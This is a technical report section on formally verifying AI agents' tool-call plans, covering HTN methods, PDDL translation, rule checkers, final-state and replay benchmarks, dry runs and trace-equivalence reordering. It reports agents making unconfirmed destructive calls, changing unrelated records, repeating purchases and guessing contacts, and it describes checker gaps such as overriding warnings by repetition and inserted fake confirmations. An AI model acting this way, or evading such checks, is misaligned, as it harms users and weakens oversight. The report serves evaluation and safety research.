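### Can the task produce these calls?

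*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning is the closest classical counterpart to the problem in this report because it starts from a task instead of a goal state. A library of *methods* defines the permitted ways to break each compound task into smaller tasks, until only single actions remain. HTN verification checks whether decomposing the given task with these methods could have produced a finished sequence of actions.

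For the meeting, three methods are enough:

- "Move the meeting and tell Ana" breaks down into "reschedule" and "notify", with the condition that U comes before S.
- "Reschedule" breaks down into F and then U.
- "Notify" breaks down into C and then S.

These methods permit exactly three sequences: F, C, U, S; F, U, C, S; and C, F, U, S. They rule out sending the email first. They also rule out deleting the dentist appointment without mentioning it, because no decomposition of the task contains D. HTN verification excludes every call that the task doesn't account for, which is a big advantage over testing only a goal condition, since that permits everything the goal doesn't exclude. In terms of conformance, the methods define the permitted set $E(T)$ directly.

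The drawback is that the library has to contain every acceptable route. If the calendar has no update function, the agent might delete the event and create a new one at 3 pm. The verifier would reject that good plan until someone wrote a method for it. If someone wrote a method that clears conflicting appointments first, D would pass.

HTN verification is also harder to compute. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A classical validator can run through the actions, but an HTN verifier receives the calls without the decomposition that produced them. When subtasks may interleave, it has to work out which call belongs to which subtask, and the number of possibilities grows quickly if, for example, the agent has to notify twenty people about several meetings. If every method fixes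 a strict order and subtasks never interleave, the problem is much like parsing a sentence with a grammar and takes polynomial time.

For office errands of a dozen calls, this complexity result probably matters less than it seems. The agent could also submit the decomposition with the plan, and a given decomposition is quick to check. The main obstacle is writing the methods. A similar approach by He and colleagues uses a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation or issuing a refund, although they check the combined plan against rules rather than checking whether a task could have produced it. With the library, 65 of 68 rounds of planning led to a plan that the prover could verify, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

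### How much the language model writes

None of these checkers can process English, so a person or a program has to write the facts, rules or methods they use. Current systems differ mostly in how much of this writing a language model does.

In Shrestha and colleagues' system, the language model only lists the results the user asked for, with one goal for each. Ordinary code compiles the agent's catalogue of tools into PDDL, taking each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A classical planner then searches for the shortest sequence of calls that reaches the goals. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, report a similar view from several studies, that language models should make formal planners easier to use rather than replace them.

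The planner can't know what the tools will return, so the facts record only that a value is available. One of Shrestha and colleagues' requests is for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The abstract plan has five actions (a city lookup, a date lookup and three forecasts), but the actual run takes seven calls because each city and each date needs its own lookup. A language model proposes the extra calls during execution, and ordinary code accepts a call only if it helps supply an input that a pending call needs and leaves the rest of the plan valid. In the meeting example, D doesn't help supply any such input, so the system would reject it.

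The model never writes an argument value either. It cites a source, which can be a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier tool's response, and the code copies or converts the value. This solves the problem VISTA's rule had with the event identifier from F, but it doesn't prevent an email to the wrong Ana. Her address has a proper source, and a language model checks whether it belongs to the intended person only after the call has run and the email has been sent.

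In all 15 comparisons, across four benchmarks and three language models, this design beat an agent that picks its calls in a simple loop. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the score on the ToolSandbox benchmark rose from 52.3 to 81.2. Much of that gain came from tasks in which a tool works only in certain device settings, where the score rose from 62.8 to 98.4. Shrestha and colleagues had written those dependencies by hand, and the simple agent's score rose to 79.6 when its prompt included the same rules. The classical planner's benefit depends on the model. When a language model ordered the calls instead, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with the two open models, but by at most 4.8 points with GPT-5 mini.

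In *VeriSafe Agent*, a system for agents that operate phone apps, the language model writes the rules but developers choose the vocabulary. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, ask the developer of each app to declare the states that matter, such as the name of a restaurant or the time of a booking. The model then translates the user's instruction into rules over those states. "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" leads to

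$$\text{RestaurantInfo}(\text{name}=R) \land \text{ReserveInfo}(\text{date}=\text{Today},\ \text{time}<19{:}00,\ \text{available}) \rightarrow \text{Reserve}.$$

Before a tap takes effect, the app reports the change it would cause, and the checker evaluates the conditions. If a condition is false in the middle of a task, the agent gets a warning, which it can override by repeating the action. The checker blocks any action that would complete one of the rules' objectives, such as the booking, unless every condition holds. This block depends on the agent itself flagging those actions as critical. If it fails to, a false condition triggers only the warning.

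Lee and colleagues tested the system in 2025 with GPT-4o on 300 instructions for 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the instruction in half of the cases, and in the rest the team had changed a detail of the instruction to create a mismatch. The checker was right in 94.3% of cases, and in 98.33% when it could reuse predicates from earlier translations of the instruction. On simple instructions, it was right in 95.6% of cases without reuse, against 94.8% for a language model that looked at the screen after each action. On 50 longer and more complicated instructions, the figures were 88% and 76%. The checker also gave its verdict in time to stop the action. A language model that judged actions beforehand was right in 80.4% of the simple cases and 68% of the complicated ones.

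However, part of the check relies on approximate matching rather than logic. To match "Jan 01" with "January 1st", the system converts both strings into vectors and accepts a similarity of 0.7 or more. This is sensible for dates, but the system might also accept a different person with a similar name.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) gives the language model the most freedom. The model translates the instruction into a goal in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A second model call breaks the goal into steps with preconditions and postconditions, and lists dangerous patterns, such as a command that erases a disk. At run time, a Prolog program allows a step only if an earlier step has established its precondition. When the agent says it has finished, the program also checks whether the last planned postcondition has been reached. If the program rejects an action,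 the agent can revise it up to three times, after which an ordinary action goes ahead even if the program still rejects it.

On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a 0–3 scale. The program approved about half of the 1,081 proposed actions outright and sent 27.0% back for revision, mostly because the agent had skipped a step or declared success too early. Failures remained most common with smart-home devices (48%) and finance (47%), where the conditions are harder to express as predicates.

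Some of the improvement may not come from verification. The stronger reasoning model o1 wrote the plan that guided the agent, and the baseline agent had no such plan. The system also inserted a user confirmation into the run's record for 21.4% of the actions, with no real user present, and a language model that scores the run for safety may well rate it as safer because of these confirmations.

### When the translation is wrong

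All of these checks test whether a plan fits a specification, which may not match what the user meant. A wrong formula can also do more harm than an uncertain verdict from a judge, because people trust a proof.

The published examples contain errors of this kind. Batole and colleagues translate "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000" into a goal that correctly includes the threshold of 1,000, but the steps that the program enforces never compare the balance with it. The first step establishes "balance known", and the transfer requires "balance known". An agent that found $800 in the account would meet this precondition, and only the request for confirmation could prevent the transfer. The translation of the restaurant rule adds "Today", although the user never specified a day. That is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong if the conversation was about Saturday.

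Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring the accuracy lost in translation in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans in English from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, and had the models turn each plan into a *Kripke structure*, a graph $K = (S, S_0, R, L)$ with states $S$, initial states $S_0$, permitted transitions $R$, and a labelling $L$ that gives the facts true in each state. The same language model wrote the goal as an LTL formula of the form "eventually the goal holds". A model checker, a program that searches the graph for a run that violates the formula, then decided whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the models also judged the plans directly.

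| Model | Method | No verdict (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checker | 34.61 | 52.06 | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgment | 0 | 80.37 | 79.95 |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checker | 6.87 | 95.89 | 96.30 |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgment | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 |

Ramani and colleagues emphasise the F1 of 96.30% with GPT-5, a large improvement on GPT-4o. But without the formal step, both models did better and GPT-5 took about a third of the time. The accuracy also leaves out the 6.87% of cases whose output didn't parse. Counting those as errors would lower it to about 89%.

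A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was correct. Ramani and colleagues didn't systematically check the meaning of the translations, and they found cases in which GPT-5's model of a plan passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. Because one language model wrote both the graph and the formula, a single misreading could affect both, and the checker would then find that they agree. The study therefore gives little reason to add a model checker after GPT-5 for short plans with clearly stated rules. It doesn't test the situations where formal checking should help most, such as when plans are long or have many branches, or when an attacker addresses text to the judge.

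*Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark, tests how well language models translate planning problems from English into PDDL. It must check whether a model's PDDL means the same as a correct version. Comparing the text isn't enough, since two equivalent versions may name the objects differently or list the facts in another order. Running a planner isn't enough either, because it can solve a PDDL problem that doesn't match the English one.

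The benchmark therefore turns each problem into a graph in which objects are nodes and facts connect them, with one part for the initial state and another for the goal. It first completes each problem's goal by adding every fact that the stated facts imply. For example, if there are only three blocks and the goal is to have *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*, then *c* must be on the table, even if the author didn't write that down. The program then looks for an *isomorphism* between the two graphs, a way of renaming the objects in one so that it becomes identical to the other. If one exists, the problems are equivalent. This tests whether two *tasks* are equivalent, which most work on checking plans takes for granted.

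*Planetarium* (2024) reports that 96.1% of GPT-4o's PDDL descriptions parsed and 94.4% were valid and seemingly correct, but only 24.8% were actually correct. So in roughly seven cases out of ten, a planner or validator would have processed the wrong problem without reporting an error. The best result that Dantas and colleagues quote from the benchmark is 34.2%. The domains are also simple, and include stacking blocks and carrying objects with a gripper.

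These figures are for models from 2024, and current ones very probably do better. In the study by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5's verdicts could hardly have been right so often if three-quarters of its translations had been wrong. But getting the verdict of valid or invalid right is a much weaker test of a translation than isomorphism. Dantas and colleagues also still rely on the old figures in their 2026 survey, where they call specification the field's bottleneck. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

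More recent evidence of translation errors comes from He and colleagues. They had a language model draft their specifications, then compared the drafts with the policy documents clause by clause. When they audited their experimental results, they still found wrong or missing rules, which they corrected. The perfect conformance they report is therefore to specifications they revised during the study. Most organisations won't have test results to audit before they deploy an agent.

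### Asking the user, showing the specification, narrowing the domain

Some translation errors come from gaps in the request. "Tell Ana" doesn't specify which Ana, but a formula has to refer to a particular person. The agent can ask the user, and Shrestha and colleagues let theirs stop and ask for clarification when it can't find a source for an input. But that rule wouldn't trigger a question if the agent had found the wrong Ana's address, because the input would then have a source.

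It is hard to know when a question is worth interrupting the user. An ambiguity like Ana's appears only after C has returned two people, so asking at the start would usually waste the user's time. A designer can have the checker test for this ambiguity by giving S the precondition that exactly one contact matches the name. If two match, the precondition fails and the agent has to ask.

Other gaps in the request, such as whether the other guests may be told the new time, never show up in a tool's result. A system could translate the request into a specification several times and check the plan against each version. If the plan passes every check, the user doesn't need to clarify anything. If it passes only some, the system can ask the user about the difference that changed the result. This wouldn't help when a model mistranslates the request in the same way every time.

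Users could also review the specification, but few can read Prolog or temporal logic. Lee and colleagues have a second language model translate the rules back into English and a third compare the result with the original instruction. Showing the user the English version instead would let someone who knows what the request meant check it. A user who read "Book a table at R for today before 7 pm" could easily spot the invented date.

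People will probably find it harder to notice a missing condition. In the transfer to Alice, the goal included the threshold but the steps that the program enforced did not, so a user who reviewed the goal would have approved it. The review has to cover the rules that the checker applies, but it might work better if it showed users examples of what those rules allow. A user who learns that the specification would let the agent delete the dentist appointment will object at once, without having to think of the missing condition.

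The best-supported reply is to narrow the domain. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Chen and colleagues translated travel requests into constraints for a solver and succeeded on 93.9% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, found workable plans for only 10% on its own. Travel requests mostly involve the same few things, such as dates, budgets and cities, so translating them allows far fewer mistakes than translating an arbitrary errand.

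A company can go further and have people write the rules once for all requests. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translating from English by writing their rules directly in terms of the tools and their arguments, though they acknowledge that this leaves the work to experts in each domain. He et al. needed a few hours for each of their three domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. That is little work for an airline that handles thousands of cancellations under the same policy.

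But such rules cover only the policy, not the individual request. An agent can follow every airline rule and still cancel the wrong customer's trip. He and colleagues rely on the benchmark's own scoring to find out whether the user got what they wanted. The same division would suit a personal assistant. Someone can formalise the standing rule that the agent never deletes an event the user didn't mention by hand and test it in advance, but the new time and the right Ana still have to come from the user's sentence in each request.

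## Comparing a plan with a reference by its calls and its final state

He and colleagues relied on the benchmark's own scoring to determine whether the customer got what they wanted. Benchmarks often check this with a program that compares the final state of the calendar, mailbox or order database with the state the task should have produced. The program mostly ignores the steps the agent took to get there.

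One reason to compare final states is that different sequences of calls can complete the same task. A user who wants a meeting moved doesn't care whether the agent looked up Ana before or after looking up the event, or opened the event twice. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, generated simulated office tasks with two correct plans each, one efficient and one wasteful. On their test tasks, the wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls and the efficient ones 2.11, and both kinds reached the goal. A checker that compares calls needs some way to recognise such plans as equivalent, which a checker that compares final states doesn't need.

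Judging by outcome also removes the need for the classical validator's table of preconditions and effects, because if the tools run, the checker can inspect what they did. Like the formal checks, the comparison does not follow instructions hidden in an email.

### Matching the calls

Comparing calls takes less compute than comparing final states, because nothing has to run. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, uses this method for its single-turn prompts. It parses each call into a syntax tree, which holds the function's name with its arguments as branches, and compares the tree with that of a reference call. Parsing removes differences in spacing or quotation marks, so they don't affect the comparison.

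A plan and its reference may write the same value differently. Kovalenko and Redchych mention a prompt in which the user wrote "Chi-town" but the reference expects "Chicago, IL". Whether that mismatch matters depends on the tool, because some weather services would accept the nickname and others would return an error.

The parser can also distort the score. BFCL's official parser found no call in any answer from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that mostly wrote its calls as code inside prose. The model therefore scored 0% on every prompt that required a call and 100% on those that required none. When Kovalenko and Redchych parsed the same answers more leniently, it scored 24.7% on the benchmark's own call prompts and 87.5% on the prompts that required no call. Even a perfect parser would not solve the larger problem that a well-formed call may repeat an earlier one or delete something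 without asking.

*Canonicalization* rewrites both calls into one standard form before comparing them. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make agents faster. A small draft model predicts a large model's next few calls, and LEAP accepts a prediction only if its tool name and sorted arguments equal those the large model then produces. Such a strict test suits this purpose because a false mismatch only wastes time, since the large model's own call runs instead.

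Requiring a plan's calls to match a reference is much too strict a test of whether the plan is right. Xu and colleagues checked how often Qwen3-32B chose the same action when it reasoned again from the same context. The actions matched in 97.3% of cases on one planning benchmark but in only 65.0% on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A model whose own choices vary that much will often fail to match a reference too.

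The outcomes were steadier than the calls. The speed-up method can send a run down a different path from the one the large model would take alone, yet in 16 comparisons on two tool benchmarks the number of solved tasks never changed by more than three, out of 40 or 60. (These are totals, so some tasks may have flipped in each direction and cancelled out.)

A language model could judge whether two differently written calls do the same thing. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, tried this to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs. They asked GPT-4.1 to judge the logical relation between two actions as if they were sentences. *Entailment* in both directions means the actions are functionally equivalent, *contradiction* means they are incompatible, and *neutral* covers unclear cases. To test GPT-4.1's judgements,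 they grouped pairs of tool calls by what the two calls had in common.

| Pair of calls | Pairs | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

A program that answered "entailment" for identical calls and "contradiction" for everything else would agree with about 98% of the verdicts that Abichandani and colleagues take as a sign that the judge can tell calls apart. The language model could have improved on that program only in the 6.1% of the middle row, about 21 pairs, where it accepted different arguments as equivalent. It never accepted two different tools as equivalent, so it would presumably reject an agent that deletes the meeting and creates it again at 3 pm.

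The judge agreed with a human on 29 of 30 pairs, and with other large language models on 95% to 98%. This suggests that the judge is reliable on single pairs of calls, but the method also pairs calls by their position in the run. In an example from Abichandani and colleagues, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first. Both runs end with the same confirmation, but the method counts their first two steps as contradictions. Abichandani and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure differences between paths. If the measure were used to check plans, it would count F, C and C, F as contradicting each other at both steps, although both calls only read data.

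### Final state and required calls

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, combine the two kinds of comparison. They train tool-calling agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their score for a trace $\tau$ is a product of two terms,

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{state}}(\tau) \cdot R_{\text{action}}(\tau),$$

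and each term is either 0 or 1. $R_{\text{state}}$ is 1 if the environment ends in the same state as it does after a replay of the reference calls, for example with identical files or database records. $R_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if every essential call in the reference also occurs somewhere in the trace with the correct arguments. The definition contains no condition on order, so as written it accepts the essential calls in any order, with any number of other calls among them.

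The second term, coverage of required calls, is needed because the final state can be correct even when the agent has done nothing. If the user only asks when the planning meeting is, an agent that makes no calls leaves the calendar as it should be, and only the coverage term shows that it failed. But coverage does not detect extra calls. In the meeting example, let X be a call that emails the guest list to an outside address, and M a call that searches a manager's mailbox. Suppose the comparison of states ignores event identifiers and the wording of emails.

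| Trace | Required calls present | Same calendar | Same calendar and sent mail | Conforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, C, U, S | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F, C, D, U, S | Yes | No | No | No |
| F, C, U, S, X | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| F, M, C, U, S | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| F, C, delete meeting, create it at 3 pm, S | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trace that deletes the dentist appointment has full coverage, so only the check on the calendar's final state catches it. The trace that leaks the guest list passes both checks unless the state includes sent mail, and the one that searches the manager's mailbox passes both either way. Coverage also rejects the one unusual route that completes the task, so adding it gives up some of the tolerance that made judging by outcome attractive. It would be better to require specific calls only where the task depends on them, such as a lookup whose result the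 user asked for.

With this reward and their training method, Zhong and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter open model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 11.25% to 85.00%. The best commercial model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 61.25%. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 80 tasks. The small model had also trained on the benchmark's own reference solutions, and the commercial models presumably had not done so for this test, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the form of those solutions.

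### Replaying the trace on a fresh copy

Kovalenko and Redchych's EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, avoids comparing the whole state with a reference. Each tool has a declared effect of one of four kinds: computing something without touching the state, reading, writing in a way that someone can correct later, or taking a *destructive* action that nobody can undo. Kovalenko and Redchych also use these declarations to find and remove wasteful calls. One kind of task, moving an event and emailing the attendees, is almost exactly the running example.

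The verifier takes the recorded calls and proceeds as follows.

1. It builds a fresh copy of the starting state and runs the calls on it.
2. It tests the goal conditions, for instance that the meeting is at 3 pm and that Ana has an email containing the new time.
3. It checks that the agent's final answer contains the facts the task requires.
4. It looks for changes to anything outside the goal. A single such *collateral* change fails the task.
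5. It checks three rules of conduct: a destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent must not repeat a write that has a further effect the second time, and it must read a record before changing it.

The deletion of the dentist appointment fails at step 4, even though nobody predicted it. This is the advantage over a list of forbidden actions, such as the $O$ in Zhang and colleagues' authorization contract, because whoever writes the task states what may change and the verifier treats every other change as a fault. An email to the wrong Ana fails at step 2, provided the goal condition gives the right Ana's address and not just her first name.

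The plan F, C, U, S also fails, though less obviously. EffectWorld classes sending an email as destructive because the recipient will have read it, so the agent must propose sending it and wait for the user to agree, even though the user has just asked for it. The agent may skip this step if the user says there is no need to ask.

In the headline result, the untrained base model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending emails or moving events. The tasks themselves ask for emails and cancellations, so many of the 94 calls were probably things the user wanted, made without the second confirmation that the system prompt required. The count is therefore a better measure of whether the model followed that rule than of how much damage it did.

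The rate of collateral changes is closer to a measure of damage. The base model changed something unrelated in 10.2% of the 498 tasks when it could issue several dependent calls in one turn, and in 12.2% when it made one call at a time. Training on correct example traces reduced the rate to zero on this kind of task and raised success from about half to at least 99%.

The improvement carried over only partly to tools the model had never seen. On 547 tasks in a simulated online shop, the best-documented version of the trained model succeeded in 82.6%, compared with 74.4% for the base model. But its unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24, and its rate of collateral changes rose from 2.2% to 7.7%. In one run, a trained model bought an item correctly after a confirmation, then ordered it twice more because the simulated user was unhappy with the wording of its answer.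 The success rate alone would have shown only the improvement, so it is worth reporting the kinds of failure separately.

Some of EffectWorld's harder tasks also pose the problem of the two Anas, in which two contacts share a first name and the agent has to ask which one the user means before it changes anything. Guessing counts as a failure even when the guess is right. The base model and every trained version scored zero. One trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of the 45 tasks where it had to schedule a meeting with such a contact. A checker that looked only at the final calendar might have passed many of the other 23, even though the agent had guessed whom to invite.

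AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, runs an agent's code against nine simulated apps and then applies unit tests to the final database, including tests for unintended changes. Someone has to write those tests for each task, whereas EffectWorld derives its conduct rules from the tools' declarations. The τ-bench family puts the agent in a conversation with a simulated customer and scores it against a company's written policies, so asking before cancelling can be part of the task. In 2026, Xu et al. and Abichandani et al. both used the 2025 version, τ²-bench.

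### What the method needs and what it misses

All of this depends on someone knowing the right result. In a benchmark, the author writes the goal conditions along with the request, or a program generates both. When a real user asks for something new, no reference exists, and writing goal conditions means translating the request, which is prone to the errors described in the previous section.

Comparing several runs of the same agent doesn't require a reference, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. Abichandani and colleagues trained models to behave more consistently, and on one task the training made a model's results vary less but also made it fail more often.

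The rule against collateral changes probably transfers best to real use because it needs only a list of what the request allows the agent to change, not the full result. For the meeting, that list is one event and one outgoing email, which a user could check in a few seconds. The list must also allow for changes the software makes by itself, such as copying the event to the guests' calendars, or the rule will reject good plans.

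A final state also leaves out mistakes that outsiders saw before the agent corrected them, like the false notice of a 2:30 meeting. A replay tests a plan from only one starting state. The order F, C, S, U passes as long as U succeeds, so a checker would have to replay the plan with a failing U to find the fault in sending the email before U.

The most practical objection is that a comparison made after the real run comes too late to stop the email.

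### Running the plan on a copy first

The reply to that objection is a *dry run*, in which the agent makes its calls on a copy of the environment and a checker inspects the result before anything real changes. LEAP already has the machinery for this, although its purpose is speed. It runs the draft model's proposed calls in a copy of the environment. If the large model agrees with them, the copy becomes the real environment and the calls don't run again, so the dry run and the real run can't differ.

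Rehearsing calls on a copy of the environment and then making that copy the real one works when the operator owns the whole environment. Xu and colleagues tested it only on local simulated tools. An agent that uses somebody else's calendar and mail server through MCP usually can't copy or replace them, so it has to rehearse on an imitation. Rehearsal also takes longer when the tools are slow. When Xu and colleagues added five seconds to every tool step, LEAP's speedup on τ²-bench fell from 1.58× to 1.20×, partly because the proposed calls were delayed too.

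Few studies have measured how faithfully simulated tools imitate real ones. The best-known figure dates back to 2024, when Ruan and colleagues had people review the failures that agents produced with ToolEmu, their system for simulating tools with a language model. The reviewers judged that 68.8% of these would be failures in the real world. Ordinary code that imitates one particular calendar should be more faithful than ToolEmu's language model, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Kovalenko and Redchych compared their simulated tools with a live service.

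Some of the gaps are known in advance. EffectWorld's tasks don't include tools that time out and need a retry. Its simulated user agrees to every proposal it recognises, even one about the wrong person. In one test, the agent found no message from the sender the user had named and offered to reply to somebody else instead, and the simulated user agreed. A real user would very likely have stopped it, so here the simulation makes the agent look more harmful than it would be. An imitation calendar that sends no automatic notices makes the agent look less harmful than it would be, which is the more dangerous error. A written model of the calendar that omits the notices has the same flaw.

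The real calendar can also change between the dry run and the actual run, for example if somebody books 3 pm. The agent may also choose different calls if it starts again from the request. It is therefore safer to execute the exact calls that passed the dry run than to let the agent plan again, and to check just before each write that the records the plan relied on haven't changed. For the email, the dry run can at least show the recipient and text before the message is sent.

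## Reordering tool calls that do not interact

A dry run needs a copy of the calendar and the mail server, and its result holds only for that copy's starting state. When two plans contain the same calls in a different order, a checker can compare them without a copy if every tool declares which resources it reads and writes. The checker can prove from these declarations that both orders give the same results from any starting state. It doesn't need a language model or a reference plan known to be correct, and it can finish before the agent makes any calls. Compilers use the same reasoning to reorder instructions. Kovalenko and Redchych, who built the simulated office EffectWorld, trace their version to the effect systems that John Lucassen and David Gifford described in 1988.

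Such a proof shows that two plans are equivalent, not that either one conforms to the task. If a user or judge has accepted one order of calls, or that order has passed a dry run, the agent may use any equivalent order, unless the order itself was part of what made the plan acceptable.

### When two calls may change places

The *footprint* of a call $a$ consists of the resources it reads, $R(a)$, and the resources it writes, $W(a)$. Two neighbouring calls $a$ and $b$ may change places if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes:

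$$W(a) \cap \bigl(R(b) \cup W(b)\bigr) = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad W(b) \cap \bigl(R(a) \cup W(a)\bigr) = \emptyset.$$

Since $b$ doesn't write to anything that $a$ reads, $a$ returns the same result and makes the same changes whether it runs first or second. The same holds for $b$. Because the two calls write to different places, neither can overwrite the other's changes.

*Conflict-Freedom as a Progress Condition* (Kuznetsov, Sutra and Toyos-Marfurt, 2026) defines two operations as commuting if both orders give the same responses and the same final state. Calls with disjoint footprints always commute, but some calls with overlapping footprints do too. In the paper's example of a shared counter, two increments commute even though both write to the counter, while an increment and a read do not. Two calls that add guests to the same meeting probably also commute, since the order of the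 guest list doesn't matter. A checker that uses only footprints will not allow those two calls to be swapped, which is safe but slightly less flexible.

EffectWorld describes a call's footprint as a pattern over its arguments. Updating an event reads and writes that one event, while searching for events reads all of them. If an argument is still unknown when the checker analyses the plan, the checker uses a wildcard. It therefore treats two updates as conflicting if their event identifiers come from searches that have not yet run, because both updates might affect the same event. If the searches then return different events, the updates no longer conflict.

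Two calls may need to stay in order even when their footprints are disjoint. C reads the address book and S writes to the mailbox, but S can't run until C has supplied the address. In *Resourceful traces for commuting processes*, Earnshaw, Nester and Román (2025) distinguish two meanings of "resource". One is a shared device, such as a printer or database, which forces an order only between jobs that use it. The other is data that one action produces and another consumes, such as the document to print. A checker of tool calls should therefore treat two calls as *dependent* if their footprints conflict or if one uses the other's result.

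### Mazurkiewicz traces

The Polish computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz extended this idea from pairs of actions to whole sequences. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (de Colnet, Meel and Mathur, 2026) defines two sequences as equivalent if repeated swaps of neighbouring independent actions can turn one into the other. All the sequences equivalent to a given one form a *Mazurkiewicz trace*. The name is confusing here, because such a trace is a set of possible orders, not the record of a run.

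Nobody has to search for the right series of swaps. Kuznetsov and colleagues give a direct test, by which two sequences are equivalent if

- they contain the same calls, each the same number of times, and
- every dependent pair of calls comes in the same order in both.

A plan of twelve calls has 66 pairs, so the test takes almost no time. "The same calls" includes the arguments, so a plan that writes to the wrong Ana is not equivalent to one that writes to the right one. Kuznetsov and colleagues also give a machine-checked proof that each operation returns the same value in every sequence of the class. For an agent, this is a stronger guarantee than reaching the same final state, because its answer to the user may depend on what its calls returned.

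Approving one order then approves every order in its class. Programs that search for bugs in concurrent software already use a technique called partial-order reduction, which explores only one order per class where possible. A dry run could do the same for a plan that doesn't fully specify the order of its calls.

Plans with loops are harder to analyse. De Colnet and colleagues represent a program as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted steps, and ask how many classes its runs of a given length fall into. Counting the classes is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a problem such as a large timetable, even when each step leads to only one next state and the runs themselves are easy to count. They offer a fast randomised method for estimating the number of classes. Recognising a reordered loop can also be difficult. If a plan repeats three mutually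 independent calls *a*, *b*, *c* any number of times, its reorderings are all the sequences with equally many of each, and no finite automaton can recognise that set. For an office errand, unrolling the loop avoids both difficulties.

### The orders of the meeting plan

Four calls have $4! = 24$ possible orders. U needs the event identifier from F, which rules out half of them. S needs the address from C, which rules out half of the rest and leaves six.

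| Order | Calendar update before email |
|---|---|
| F, C, U, S | Yes |
| F, U, C, S | Yes |
| C, F, U, S | Yes |
| F, C, S, U | No |
| C, F, S, U | No |
| C, S, F, U | No |

Only the pairs F–U and C–S are dependent. F and U have a second dependency, because F reads the calendar entries and U changes one of them. The other four pairs are independent. For example, U writes to the calendar and S writes to the mailbox. All six orders therefore belong to the same Mazurkiewicz trace.

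By this measure, a plan that tells Ana first and moves the meeting afterwards is equivalent to the plan the user wanted. This holds if every call succeeds, since the calendar and the email are then the same in all six cases. But U might fail, and the email reports the update as done, so the update should come first. No footprint contains this reason, because a mail tool's declaration can't depend on the content of a particular message.

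Marking U and S as dependent isn't enough either. The six orders then split into two classes of three, one with the update first and one with the email first, and the test doesn't show which class is right. It only preserves the order of U and S in the starting plan. Someone has to specify which comes first, for example with the temporal formula that forbids announcing the new time before the update. The HTN methods permitted exactly the first three orders in the table because their author had written that constraint into them.

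A planner can sometimes supply the constraint without a separate rule. Suppose the email takes the time from U's result instead of from text the model typed. S then uses U's output, so the ordinary test for data dependencies keeps the two calls in the right order. This works only if the agent builds its messages that way, and a model writing a note to Ana may type the time itself.

### Removing constraints from a finished plan

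Researchers in classical planning studied a closely related problem long before language models. A planner often puts every action in a strict sequence when the task requires only some of that order. A partial-order plan $\langle A, \prec \rangle$ consists of a set of actions $A$ and ordering constraints $\prec$, and it is valid if every sequence of those actions that respects the constraints reaches the goal. A *deordering* removes constraints while keeping the plan valid. A *reordering* also keeps the same actions and a valid plan, but it can add or reverse constraints as well as remove them. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) still builds on these definitions and treats both operations as useful because they let an executor postpone decisions until the plan runs.

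Christer Bäckström showed in 1998 how hard these operations are, in an article now online as *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011). His example is a factory that assembles toy cars in nine actions, which take 29 units of time when carried out one after another. The best deordering takes 25, because a few steps can overlap, and the best reordering takes 16. The original plan mounts the wheels before the top, and the factory can't do both at once. A deordering has to keep that order, but a reordering can reverse it, so the factory can mount the top while it prepares the wheels.

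The difficulty depends on which kind of improvement the planner wants.

| Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A deordering from which no further constraint can go | Polynomial time, if validity is quick to test |
| The deordering or reordering with the fewest constraints | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate |
| The fastest parallel deordering | NP-hard in general, polynomial for most common planning languages if the plan already orders every conflicting pair |
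| The fastest parallel reordering | NP-hard even under severe restrictions |

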